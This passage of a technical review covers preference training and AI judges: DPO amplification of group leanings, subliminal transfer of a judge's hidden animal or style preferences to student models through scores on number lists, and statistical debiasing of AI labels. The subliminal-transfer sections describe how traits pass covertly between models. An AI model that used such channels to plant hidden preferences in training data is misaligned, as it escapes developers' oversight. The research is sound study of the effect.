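They then made eleven datasets for each comparison, in which the share of examples favouring the first group's answer over the second's rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all with pretraining only. They first trained each model to imitate example answers, then trained some with DPO, some with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and some with both, in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question and training makes those that score above their average more probable.

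Only the DPO stage used preference labels. Each pair consisted of the two groups' majority answers, and the mixture set how often the label favoured each group. So, unlike in UltraFeedback, the researchers knew whose opinion each label represented.

They measured the result with an agreement score:

Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, and n₂ is the number on which it gives the second group's. A score of 0.5 means the model gives each group's answer equally often. If p is the first group's share of the training data, the amplification score is Agr − p when p is above 0.5 and p − Agr when p is below 0.5. The amplification score is positive when the model is more one-sided than its data. For example, when 60% of the DPO labels favoured the Democratic answer, Llama's agreement with Democrats was 0.75, an amplification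 of 15 points. When 40% did, its agreement was 0.24.

The table gives Llama's average amplification for party, in percentage points, across the mixtures from 10% to 90%, excluding 50%. The highest possible average is 25.

| Training | Questions in the training data | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | +13.8 | −4.7 |
| Example answers, then DPO | +17.9 | −2.0 |
| Example answers, then GRPO | +11.4 | −5.5 |
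| Example answers, DPO, then GRPO | +0.2 | −10.5 |
| Example answers, GRPO, then DPO | +17.3 | −4.1 |

On new questions, the models with negative scores still leaned towards the group that dominated the data, but by less than the data did.

Part of the amplification arises because the score counts only the model's most probable answer, so a model that gives the Democratic answer a 60% probability counts as agreeing with Democrats completely on that question. When Liu and colleagues used the whole distribution of answers instead, amplification fell for all five kinds of training, but some remained. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before they answered.

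### Why evenly divided labels can leave a leaning in place

A developer who finds that a model favours one group might try to correct it with balanced data. Liu and colleagues tested this on eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. For each version, a second round of example answers with a mixture somewhere between 40% and 60% brought agreement to 0.5.

DPO with balanced labels changed the models' political leanings little. The model trained only on Republican answers kept favouring Republican answers until 70% of the labels favoured the Democratic one.

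The DPO loss explains why. Its frozen reference copy, π₀, is the model as it was when DPO began. Let A and B be the two groups' answers, and let

z = β × (log[π(A)/π(B)] − log[π₀(A)/π₀(B)])

This is β times the change in the log odds of A over B since the start. If a share p of the labels favours A, the average loss has the same form as the loss for soft labels, so it is lowest when σ(z) = p. Solving for the odds gives

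final odds = starting odds × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

With balanced labels, the factor in brackets is 1, so the best final odds equal the starting odds. At the first step, examples favouring A and examples favouring B push the model equally in opposite directions, so it does not move.

Small majorities have a large effect, because β in this experiment was 0.1 and the factor is therefore raised to the tenth power. Labels that favour A 60% of the time multiply the odds by about 58, and labels that favour A 70% of the time multiply them by about 4,800. Suppose the model starts at 1,000 to 1 against A:

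| Labels favouring A | Final odds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 to 1 against |
| 60% | 17 to 1 against |
| 70% | Nearly 5 to 1 in favour |

If 60% of the labels favour A, a model that starts with even odds would end at 58 to 1 in favour of A, which helps to explain why DPO amplified the mixture so strongly. Actual training can stop well short of these values, but the formula accounts for the pattern. Unlike DPO's loss, the loss for imitating example answers doesn't include a frozen copy of the model, so it is lowest when the model gives A with probability p, wherever the model started.

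A DPO student trained on labels that represent two groups equally keeps the preferences of whoever shaped its starting model instead of becoming even-handed. Reward models similarly keep some of their base model's values.

The Llama version that had learned only Republican answers stayed on the Republican side after GRPO training on every mixture, including the one that rewarded only Democratic answers. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO learns from differences in reward among a model's own answers. If all eight answers to a question are the same, they get nearly the same reward, and the model has little to learn from.

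A model can retain an earlier leaning even after later training changes its answers. The researchers took Llama models that had ended up siding with Democrats and undid half of the last stage's change to the weights. This flipped 59% of the Democratic answers to the Republican one in models that had begun on the Republican side and gone through one further stage, compared with 1% in models that had been Democratic from the start. Two models with similar agreement scores can therefore react very differently to further changes.

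### A leaning that passes through answers to other questions

Liu and colleagues next used their opinionated Llama models as teachers on tasks that don't involve opinions. For each group comparison and kind of training, they chose two teachers that leaned in opposite directions. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from WinoGrande (deciding which of two things a sentence refers to), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school math problems). They then trained smaller student models to reproduce the answers.

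The researchers put the survey questions to the students and subtracted the agreement score of one teacher's student from that of the other teacher's student. The averages, in percentage points, were:

| | Questions from the teachers' training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B students | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |

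The students took on only 2% to 9% of the teachers' difference on the questions from the teachers' training. Each question set had 52 to 100 questions, so a three-point gap for one pair of students amounts to two or three answers. The consistency of the results is better evidence than their size, because the average gap was positive for every kind of teacher training, every task, every group comparison and every student.

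A preference for certain answer numbers, rather than for certain values, may explain the students' leanings. The survey questions and WinoGrande both have numbered options, and opinion training had changed how often the teachers chose each number. Depending on the teacher, 13% to 95% of WinoGrande answers were "1", although "1" was correct about half the time. On the religion questions, the evangelical majority's answer usually had the higher number, and the teachers that leaned evangelical chose "1" less often. A student that learned to prefer higher numbers would then look more evangelical. This can't be the whole explanation, because students also acquired a leaning from MMLU, which has lettered options, and from GSM8K, where the teacher writes out a solution.

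In all of these cases, the students imitated answers that the teacher had written, and no model compared two responses. The result therefore concerns the stage when many students imitate AI-written answers, before they are trained on preference labels. A judge has less opportunity to pass on its traits, because it only chooses between texts that another model wrote.

### Preference labels on lists of numbers

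Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a model told to love a certain animal generated lists of numbers, models trained on those lists could come to favour the animal too, although the lists never mentioned it. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether preference labels alone could pass on a model's traits. The student, Qwen 2.5 7B, had no instruction about animals. It wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt, such as a request to continue the series 796, 689, 494 with up to ten more numbers. Another copy of Qwen 2.5 7B acted as the judge. It processed every list twice, once with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and once with an instruction saying that it loved a particular animal, such as cats, and thought about them all the time.

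The judge didn't state which list it preferred. For each instruction, the researchers added up the log probabilities that the judge gave to the symbols t₁, t₂, … in the list:

s(instruction) = Σ log P(tₖ | earlier symbols, prompt, instruction)

They then scored the list by the difference:

Δs = s(loves cats) − s(neutral)

Suppose a list has a log probability of −41.2 with the cat instruction and −42.0 with the neutral one. Its score is the difference, 0.8, which means the list is about 2.2 times as probable when the judge is told to love cats. For each prompt, the highest-scoring list became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring list became the rejected one.

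One student learned from these labels and another from the same pairs with every label reversed. If the labels carry the preference, the first student should come to like cats more and the other should come to like them less. A control student learned from lists that the judge had scored with the neutral instruction only. The researchers then asked each student for its favourite among five animals, in 50 different wordings, and compared the probabilities. With DPO, the results were:

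| Animal | Normal labels, change from control | Reversed labels, change from control | Normal minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

Reversing the labels reversed the effect for cats and lions, so the effect can't be a general result of training on numbers. There was almost no effect for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues suggest that the judge's preference for pandas may have been weaker to begin with, but leave the question open.

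They also report that labels had a larger total effect for cats and lions than lists written by a biased teacher, as in the work of Cloud and colleagues. That comparison isn't quite fair, because a teacher's lists have no reversed version, so their total measures only one side. Compared with the control alone, labels had a larger effect for lions (9.51 versus 1.40), a slightly smaller one for cats (5.47 versus 6.52) and a much smaller one for pandas (0.29 versus 4.64).

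The researchers repeated the procedure with the trained students writing new lists. When students were trained to imitate the preferred lists, the effect started low but grew in the second round for all three animals, rising from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions. With DPO, the effect shrank for all three.

These labels carry a preference in the causal sense, because whoever wrote the instruction about cats determined which list won. But the labels don't match anyone's view of the lists, since a cat lover who read both would have no reason to prefer either.

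The way the researchers produced the labels limits what the experiment shows about ordinary datasets. They subtracted the neutral score, which removes influences such as how typical a list looks and leaves little besides the effect of the animal. An ordinary judge's verdict combines all of these influences.

Magistrali and colleagues also tried something closer to an ordinary judge. It saw two lists and named the one that better reflected its "inner preferences", once in each order. The table shows how often the student with normal labels gave the animal a higher probability than the student with reversed labels did, so 50% means no effect:

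| How the judge produced its labels | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in log probability | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Verdict, judge instructed to love the animal | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Verdict, biased model with the instruction | 2% | 84% | 62% |
| Verdict, biased model without the instruction | 0% | 58% | 70% |

With ordinary verdicts from the instructed judge, the effect was reversed for all three animals. A judge whose weights already held the bias did better for lions and pandas but not for cats. The reported margins of error cover only the variation among the 50 questions, so they don't show how much two identical training runs would differ. Some of the large effects in both directions may be due to chance in a single run.

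### Learning from a judge's scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems. They repeated every comparison with many pairs of training runs, and they trained the student on the judge's full score without subtracting a neutral one. They used GRPO, a training method that many developers now use with AI judges.

In each GRPO step, the student wrote eight lists for a prompt and the judge gave each list a score r. The program then turned the scores into advantages:

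A = (r − average of the eight scores) / (standard deviation of the eight scores)

If the scores average −60 with a standard deviation of 4, a list that scores −56 has an advantage of 1 and one that scores −66 has an advantage of −1.5. Training makes lists with positive advantages more probable and lists with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The student therefore learns only from how the judge scores its attempts relative to one another.

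The score was again a log probability, this time the one the judge assigned to the whole list. The lists contained either invented words or numbers such as 3.17. The students were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, and each student's judge was the same model with a preference for one animal. Some judges got this preference from an instruction and others from training on 400 questions about animals. Lists that named an animal broke the rules and received the lowest score in their group.

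Students also change during this training for reasons unrelated to animals. They learn the format, for example, and drift towards typical lists. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs with the same starting weights and the same prompts, but with judges that loved different animals, such as otters and beavers. Let B be the student's log probability for "otter" minus its log probability for "beaver", averaged over 40 questions about its favourite animal. The measure of transfer is

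S = ½ × (change in B with the otter judge − change in B with the beaver judge)

The first eight pairs of Llama runs with invented words and fine-tuned judges show why pairing was necessary. B changed by an average of −0.096 with the otter judge and −0.139 with the beaver judge, so both groups of students moved towards beavers on average. But the students with the otter judge moved less, which gives an S of 0.02 in the judge's direction. Someone who examined only those students would have concluded that the otter judge had pushed them towards beavers.

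### Many settings, small effects

Kim and Choi tested 48 settings, combining two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They dropped two settings because the student wrote too few valid lists. In 17 settings, the transfer was statistically significant at a 5% false-discovery rate, which means that about one of the 17 may be a false alarm. In all 17, the student shifted toward the judge's preference, and six of them used only numbers. The other settings showed no clear effect, which doesn't prove that there was none.

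The effects were small. At a fairly typical S of 0.035, the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names differs between the paired students by a factor of e^0.07, or about 1.07. If one student gave both animals a 50% chance, the other would give the judge's animal about 52%. Across the significant settings, the factor ranged from about 1.02 to 1.18.

Such a shift rarely changed the students' answers. In five settings with significant transfer, the share of direct answers naming the judge's animal changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. The share moved in the judge's direction by 0.5 and 0.9 points in two of the twelve settings where the researchers sampled answers, but neither change was significant after correction for twelve tests.

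### How a preference gets from the judge to the student

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, each of which can fail:

1. Emission: the judge's preference has to affect its scores by more than the scores differ between two versions of a judge that love the same animal.
2. Absorption: the lists that the judge favours have to be ones that also shift the student's own animal preference when they become more probable.
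3. Transfer: these shifts have to add up over the 80 training steps instead of cancelling out.
4. Behaviour: the change has to affect the words that the student would use in an answer.

The second stage is the least intuitive. A model uses the same weights to write lists and to talk about animals, so any change that makes a certain list more probable also slightly changes the probability of "otter". Let k be the size and direction of this side effect for a list, and let d be half the difference between the two judges' advantages for it. For the first step of training, the change in S is approximately

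ΔS ≈ η × Σ d × k

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over all the lists. If the otter judge favours lists with a positive k, the student moves towards otters. If it happens to favour lists with a negative k, the student moves away from them, although the judge's own preference is the same.

Emission was present in 45 of the 46 settings, and it had little to do with the real characteristics of otters. With invented words, judges favoured lists that shared letters with the animal's name. With numbers, they tended to favour larger or smaller ones depending on the animal, but this was unrelated to its real size. Judges told that they hated an animal largely kept these tendencies. The researchers trained students in six settings with different instructions to the judge. Transfer occurred in five settings when the judge was told that it loved the animal, in three when it was told that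 it hated the animal and in two when the instructions mentioned the animal neutrally. So the students partly picked up a side effect of having an animal's name in the judge's instructions, whatever attitude the author of the instructions had expressed.

Absorption moderately predicts where transfer happens. Across 35 settings, absorption averaged over several versions of the judge had a correlation of 0.49 with S, but the setting with the highest absorption had an S of only 0.007. The relation also changes as the student learns. Late in training, the direction of absorption matched the direction of the final result in 51 of 102 recorded pairs of runs, the rate expected by chance. Kim and Choi accept that their account can't predict the outcome of an individual run.

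They also tested the cause directly in two settings by splitting each score into the average of the two judges' scores and the part on which the judges differed. When they removed the difference, S fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one setting and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other. This confirms that the students hadn't acquired the preference from something the judges shared, though the result was nearly guaranteed, because two students trained with the same reward should turn out the same on average. They also doubled the difference, which would have given stronger evidence if the transfer had doubled too. There was no significant change in either setting, and in one the estimate fell by half.

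In a further test, the researchers replaced the scores in each group of eight lists with fixed values that kept only the ranking, and in two settings the transfer didn't detectably change. Ranking eight lists gives the same information as 28 preference labels, one for each possible pair. So labels could in principle carry the signal, provided they came from the judge's log probabilities. The experiment doesn't show that a judge's written verdicts would rank the lists the same way.

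### Less harmless preferences

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, paired with judges that loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Some of them, mainly those based on Qwen, came to describe their own manner in terms closer to the judge's. In other settings, the students' descriptions moved away from the judge's or didn't change. The choices implied by their answers changed by about one percentage point at most. Kim and Choi asked the students to describe their style, so the experiment doesn't establish that any student became ruder to users.

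Measurements made before training partly predicted which students would change. Researchers could therefore check a judge for unwanted traits by having it score the student's early attempts, though the check would cover only the traits they had thought to list.

### Judges that differ from the student

In all the experiments with significant transfer from scores or labels, the judge and the student started as the same model. Kim and Choi also gave the Llama student a Qwen judge and the Qwen student a Llama judge. The judges' animal preferences still affected their scores in 45 of 46 settings, but the judges favoured different lists than the student's own model would have. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of these settings. They also detected none in eight settings with larger judges of 8 billion parameters, even when the judge belonged to the student's own model family.

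These tests may have missed weak effects. The comparisons between judges used eight pairs of runs per setting, while every significant result in the main experiment came from at least sixteen. But averaged over all settings, transfer was clearly stronger when the judge and student were the same model.

Transfer through a teacher's own output seems to depend less on such a match. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small students on number lists from teachers that favored a particular animal. When the teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students favored the animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among them. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models with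 different starting weights and different pretraining text. The comparison with Kim and Choi is loose because the models and methods differ, but a teacher's text gives a student much more to learn from than scores on the student's own attempts.

This kind of hidden transfer is therefore unlikely with many AI-labelled datasets. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, for example, and other companies and universities used it to train students built on different models. Google's helpful-dialogue experiment is closer to the risky case, because its student learned directly from the scores of a judge that started as the same model. But the judge gave those scores under written instructions, and neither Magistrali and colleagues nor Kim and Choi tested whether such ratings can pass on a hidden preference.

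## Recovering human preferences from AI labels

Developers usually use AI labels as a cheap substitute for human labels. Many of the differences between them are systematic. For example, AI judges favor flattering answers more than people do. A statistician could therefore try to estimate these differences, subtract them, and recover what people would have chosen. Whether this works depends on what the statistician knows besides the AI labels.

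*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train a model on both human and AI labels. In the paper, g is the probability that a person drawn at random from some population prefers the first response in a pair, and g̃ is the probability that the AI judge prefers it.

### Why AI labels alone are not enough

Unlimited AI labels would determine g̃ exactly for every kind of pair. But g plays no part in producing those labels, so without further assumptions every value of g fits them equally well. Suppose a judge chooses the longer of two accurate answers 80% of the time. At least three explanations are possible, with the bonus measured in points of Bradley and Terry's hidden score:

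| Share of people who prefer the longer answer (g) | Judge's bonus for length | Judge's choice of the longer answer (g̃) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.39 | 80% |
| 20% | 2.77 | 80% |

A developer would want to keep the judge's preference for length in the first case, remove it in the second and reverse it in the third. More labels from the same judge can't help the developer tell which case applies.

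A common correction adds the suspected bias to Bradley and Terry's formula and estimates it together with quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this can't work from comparisons alone. Their formula is

P(judge prefers a, shown first, to b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) + c[x(a) − x(b)] + k )

Let r be a response's quality, and let x be 1 if the response is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The judge adds a bonus c for elaboration and a bonus k for whichever response comes first. Adding 0.5 to the quality of every elaborate response and subtracting 0.5 from c leaves every probability unchanged, so the labels can identify only the sum r + cx, which mixes quality with bias. The position bonus k is identifiable because the same two responses can appear in either order. Google's researchers could therefore cancel position bias, but not length bias, by swapping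 the responses.

Xu and colleagues checked the result on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. They moved c up and down by a full point and refitted the quality scores each time. The fit never changed, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

### Assumptions that would fix g

One assumption that would make g identifiable is a known error rate that doesn't depend on content. Suppose the judge starts from a person's choice and reverses it with probability ε, whatever the responses say. Then

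g̃ = (1 − ε)g + ε(1 − g), and so g = (g̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

If ε is 0.2 and the judge prefers a response 68% of the time, people prefer it 80% of the time. But under this assumption, the judge must be evenly split whenever people are, because random reversals favour neither side. No value of ε can therefore produce the result of the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which people chose the flattering answer about half the time and the AI judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs.

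A weaker assumption allows two error rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe the standard formula, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let q₁ be the chance that the judge picks the longer response when people prefer it, and q₀ the chance that it picks the shorter one when people prefer that. If the judge picks the longer response in a share p of all pairs, the share in which people prefer it is

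h = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For a judge with q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0.4 that picks the longer response 80% of the time, h is 50%. But the formula can give the wrong h if these rates change between datasets. Suppose the judge is less biased toward length on a second dataset, so that q₀ is 0.6, and people are again evenly split. The judge then picks the longer response 70% of the time, and the formula with the old rates gives an h of 25% instead of 50%.

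Error rates probably vary this much between datasets. In SciArena, general-purpose judges rewarded length and people did not, while in ResearchQA people rewarded length more than any judge did. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for such variation by dividing the data into regions with separate error rates. The builder must then know the rates in every region, and measuring them requires human labels.

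Another assumption is that quality is unrelated to the suspected feature, such as length, so any link between length and winning must be bias. Xu and colleagues show that the usual correction relies on this assumption without stating it. The assumption held in a test they built, where quality meant the number of true statements minus false ones, and some answers also had empty elaboration. In that test, Llama 3.1 8B identified 50% of the five best answers out of thirty without the correction and 82% with it. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. People also usually chose the longer response in MultiPref, so the assumption is likely to fail on much ordinary preference data.

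Stronger judges had less bias to correct in the first test. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all the best answers without any correction, although Xu's team tried GPT-5.1 on only three sets of answers and Claude Opus 4.8 on only one. Counting true statements is also much simpler than predicting what people prefer.

Xu and colleagues also propose a design that does make c identifiable. The builder writes a terse and an elaborate version of every answer and treats the two as equal in quality. Their quality scores then cancel when the judge compares them, so c can be estimated directly from its choices. The design works if quality means factual accuracy. If the aim is to recover human preference, the design assumes that people are indifferent between the two versions, but people chose GPT-4o's padded answers in only 33.7% of pairs.

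Using several judges would help if their errors were independent, because researchers could then estimate how often each judge errs from the pattern of agreement among three or more. But Han and Kim's three cheaper judges tended to disagree with voters on the same pairs.

A builder can also try to bring g̃ closer to g by telling the judge to ignore a feature. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* that instructions to ignore features such as citation formatting could suppress the bias. But the instructions also led judges to declare ties between answers that people had confirmed differed in quality.

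### Correcting an average with human labels

A modest number of human labels can replace these assumptions if the builder only wants an average, such as how often people prefer the longer response in a dataset. The judge labels many pairs, and both people and the judge label a smaller random sample. The estimate is

h = (AI average on the large set) + (average of human label minus AI label on the shared pairs)

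Each label counts as 1 if it favours the longer response and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and survey researchers used similar estimators long before language models existed.

Suppose the judge labels 10,000 pairs and prefers the longer response in 70% of them. People and the judge both label another 400 pairs. The judge alone prefers the longer response in 88 of these, and people alone prefer it in 16, so they disagree on 104 pairs, or 26%. The difference between people's rate of preferring the longer response and the judge's is (16 − 88)/400, or −18 percentage points. Applying this difference to the judge's 70% gives an estimate that people would prefer the longer response in 52% of pairs.

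The human labels alone also give 52%, because the judge chose the longer response in 70% of the shared pairs, the same rate as in the large set. The AI labels help check whether the 400 shared pairs are typical. If the judge had chosen the longer response in 72% of the large set, the estimate would have been 54%.

The variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p)/N + [d − (p − h)²]/n

where p is the judge's rate, d is the disagreement rate, N is the number of AI labels and n is the number of shared pairs. In the example this is 0.21/10,000 + (0.26 − 0.0324)/400, which gives a standard error of 0.024. The 400 human labels alone have a standard error of 0.025, so ten thousand AI labels have added almost nothing.

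A judge that agrees with people more often is much more useful. If it prefers the longer response 60% of the time and disagrees with people on only 10% of pairs, the standard error falls to 0.016. It would take about 970 human labels to reach the same standard error without the judge.

The builder can also give the AI labels less weight:

h = (human average) + λ × (AI average on the large set − AI average on the shared pairs)

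Setting λ = 1 gives the plain correction, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ is about 0.53 for the first judge and 0.79 for the second.

| | Judge at 70%, 26% disagreement | Judge at 60%, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, 400 human labels alone | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Standard error, plain correction | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| Equivalent number of human labels | 420 | 970 |
| Standard error, best weight | 0.022 | 0.015 |
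| Equivalent number of human labels | 530 | 1,080 |
| The same with unlimited AI labels | 540 | 1,160 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the plain correction is always more precise than the formula with two error rates, even when the builder estimates those rates from the same human labels. For the first judge, that formula has a standard error of about 0.044, so a builder would get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

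The correction doesn't require any particular pattern of errors, but the shared pairs must be a random sample of the pairs being averaged. If people label only medical questions, and the judge's bias towards length is weaker on those questions, the correction will be too small for the rest of the dataset.

### Correcting the training loss

A developer who wants to train a model needs more than one average. The student learns from thousands of different comparisons, and the judge's bias may vary among them. Xia and colleagues therefore apply the same idea to the whole DPO loss. If ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss for one labelled pair, the corrected loss is

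(1/N) Σ ℓ(AI label) − (1/n) Σ w × [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)]

The first sum runs over the N pairs that only the judge has labelled, and by itself it is ordinary DPO on AI labels. The second runs over the n pairs that both a person and the judge have labelled. The bracket measures how much the loss changes when the judge's label replaces the person's, and it is zero when the two labels agree. The weight w adjusts for differences in where the responses came from.

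To see why this works, let m be the student's margin for the first response, which is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. For many similar pairs, the AI part averages

log(1 + eᵐ) − g̃m

and is lowest when σ(m) = g̃, so the student learns the judge's preference. With w = 1, the correction adds (g̃ − g)m. The judge's probability cancels, which leaves

log(1 + eᵐ) − gm

The loss is lowest when σ(m) = g. If the judge prefers the first response 70% of the time and people prefer it 52% of the time, training on AI labels alone moves the margin m to 0.85, while training with the corrected loss moves it to 0.08.

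The cancellation holds only on average. For a single disagreement, the correction keeps falling as the student moves towards the person's choice, without reaching a minimum. Only the AI part of the loss stops the student from going too far, so the method needs AI-labelled pairs similar to the human-labelled ones.

The two sets of responses may have different authors. A developer might combine an old public dataset of human labels with AI labels on the student's own responses, for example. The weight is

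w = [A(y₁)/H(y₁)] × [A(y₂)/H(y₂)]

where A(y) is a response's probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses, and H(y) its probability under the source of the human-labelled ones. If one response is three times as likely under A as under H and the other is half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. When H is unknown, the developer has to estimate the weight. Xia's team trained a classifier to tell the two sources apart and used its predictions. The weights adjust only for the responses. The theory assumes that both sets have the same mix of prompts, and nothing in it adjusts for who labelled them.

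### What the theory guarantees

Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained student can fall short of the best model available to the method, measured by people's true reward. Apart from a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

[1/(βε)] × [ (v/N)^¼ + (vν/n)^¼ + √ν × (error in the weights) ]

Here v measures the complexity of the class of models, ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and β is DPO's usual penalty strength. The bound depends on these conditions:

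- Human preferences follow Bradley and Terry's formula, and some model in the class can represent the true reward, which is bounded.
- The reference model gives every response a probability of at least ε, and the source of the AI-labelled responses covers everything the reference model might write.
- The source of the human-labelled responses can produce any response that the AI-labelled set might contain, and very large weights are rare.
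- The class of models is simple enough for averages over a sample to be reliable for all of them at once.

The second term matters most in practice. It doesn't contain N, so if the judge keeps disagreeing with people at a fixed rate, no number of AI labels can remove it. Halving the disagreement rate has the same effect on this term as doubling the number of human labels. Because of the fourth root, halving the term takes 16 times as many human labels, or four times as many under stricter conditions that turn the fourth roots into square roots.

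Developers can't use the bound to decide how many human labels to buy, because any particular paragraph has a minuscule probability under a language model, which makes ε close to zero and the bound enormous. The condition that human preferences follow Bradley and Terry's formula is also doubtful when people disagree, because the average of several groups' preferences may not follow it even if each group's do.

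### Debiased DPO in practice

Xia's team deliberately biased each judge. For film reviews, where the student had to continue a review positively, the judge favoured the response listed first when two scores were close. For summaries of Reddit posts, it favoured longer ones, and for dialogue, it favoured responses that were more probable under its own model. The judges agreed with the target labels 63.0%, 63.1% and 67.1% of the time, respectively.

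The target labels all came from models standing in for people. A model that scores sentiment labelled the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the summaries and dialogue. By default, 20% of the pairs had target labels and the rest had labels from the biased judge. The table compares ordinary DPO on this mixture with debiased DPO, and with DPO on target labels for every pair.

| Win rate and evaluator | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, target labels only |
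|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The win rates compare the students' outputs with the starting model's continuations for film reviews, the dataset's reference summaries for summarization, and the dataset's preferred responses for dialogue. Debiased DPO did better in every row, closing between 29% and 55% of the gap between the other two columns. The gains for dialogue are uncertain because each win rate there has a margin of error of 1.8 or 1.9 points. The margins don't include differences between training runs, since each figure comes from a single trained model.

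Reweighting contributed little. For summaries, replacing the estimated weights with 1 lowered the win rate by about half a point, which is within the margin of error. The number of target labels mattered more. When 5% of the pairs had target labels, debiased DPO led ordinary DPO by 2.4 points according to Haiku and by 0.4 according to GPT-6 Luna. When 30% had them, it led by 3.8 points according to Haiku and by 1.9 according to GPT-6 Luna.

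The main comparisons don't include a student trained only on the 20% of target labels. That test would have been useful because when a judge agrees with people only about two thirds of the time, human labels alone can be almost as informative as human and AI labels together. The experiments show that correcting the AI labels is better than mixing them in uncorrected, but they don't show that using the AI labels is better than leaving them out.

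Xia's team also tested a second method, DIPO, which doesn't rely on Bradley and Terry's formula. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the student's responses to the starting model's, and corrects that estimate with human labels. For summaries, DIPO beat its uncorrected counterpart by 4.3 points with Haiku as the evaluator but trailed it by 0.6 with GPT-6 Luna. Adding a term based only on the target labels raised DIPO's win rate under both evaluators.

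### How much human labelling a judge can save

The disappointing result for the first judge in the worked example reflects a general limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied every method that combines a random sample of human labels with AI labels to give an unbiased estimate of an average. They proved that no such method beats the correction with the best weight, and that this correction can increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most

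1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels. When both options win half the time, ρ equals Cohen's kappa, so the kappas in earlier comparisons give a rough idea of the savings. A kappa of 0.22, the median for the five judges that Han and Kim compared with Arena voters, would make 400 human labels worth at most about 420. The 0.56 for PaLM 2 on summaries would make them worth about 580. Doubling their value requires a correlation of 0.71, or 85% agreement.

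The same paper also shows that, when evaluating a new model, the savings factor can't exceed two if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score, such as the share of comparisons it wins. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good and 90% of the judge's verdicts are right. At best, the judge rejects every bad answer and an equal number of good ones, which gives a savings factor of 1.8.

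The limit of two doesn't apply to either judge in the worked example, because they agree with people on 74% and 90% of pairs and b is only 52%. This is why the second judge could make 400 labels worth more than 800. The formula with ρ still applies to both judges.

High agreement between a judge and people doesn't guarantee that using the judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If people prefer one model's responses 90% of the time, and a judge randomly picks that model's responses 90% of the time, the two agree on 82% of pairs but their choices have a correlation of zero. The judge's average matches the human average, but a builder would need as many human labels to confirm this as to measure the human average directly.

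When Dorner and colleagues measured the correlations for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, the largest possible savings came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU's exam questions, savings exceeded a factor of two only when the judge was much stronger than the model it was judging. The judges in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, but the formula doesn't depend on the model, and the low kappas on Arena votes in 2026 suggest that savings on open-ended requests are still small.

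Builders could recover more of the human preferences by getting better information out of the judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict human labels from a judge's internal activity. On the misleading pairs in LLMBar, the probes matched human labels 84.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the judges' verdicts. Part of this accuracy came from surface features, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on those pairs. When the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%.

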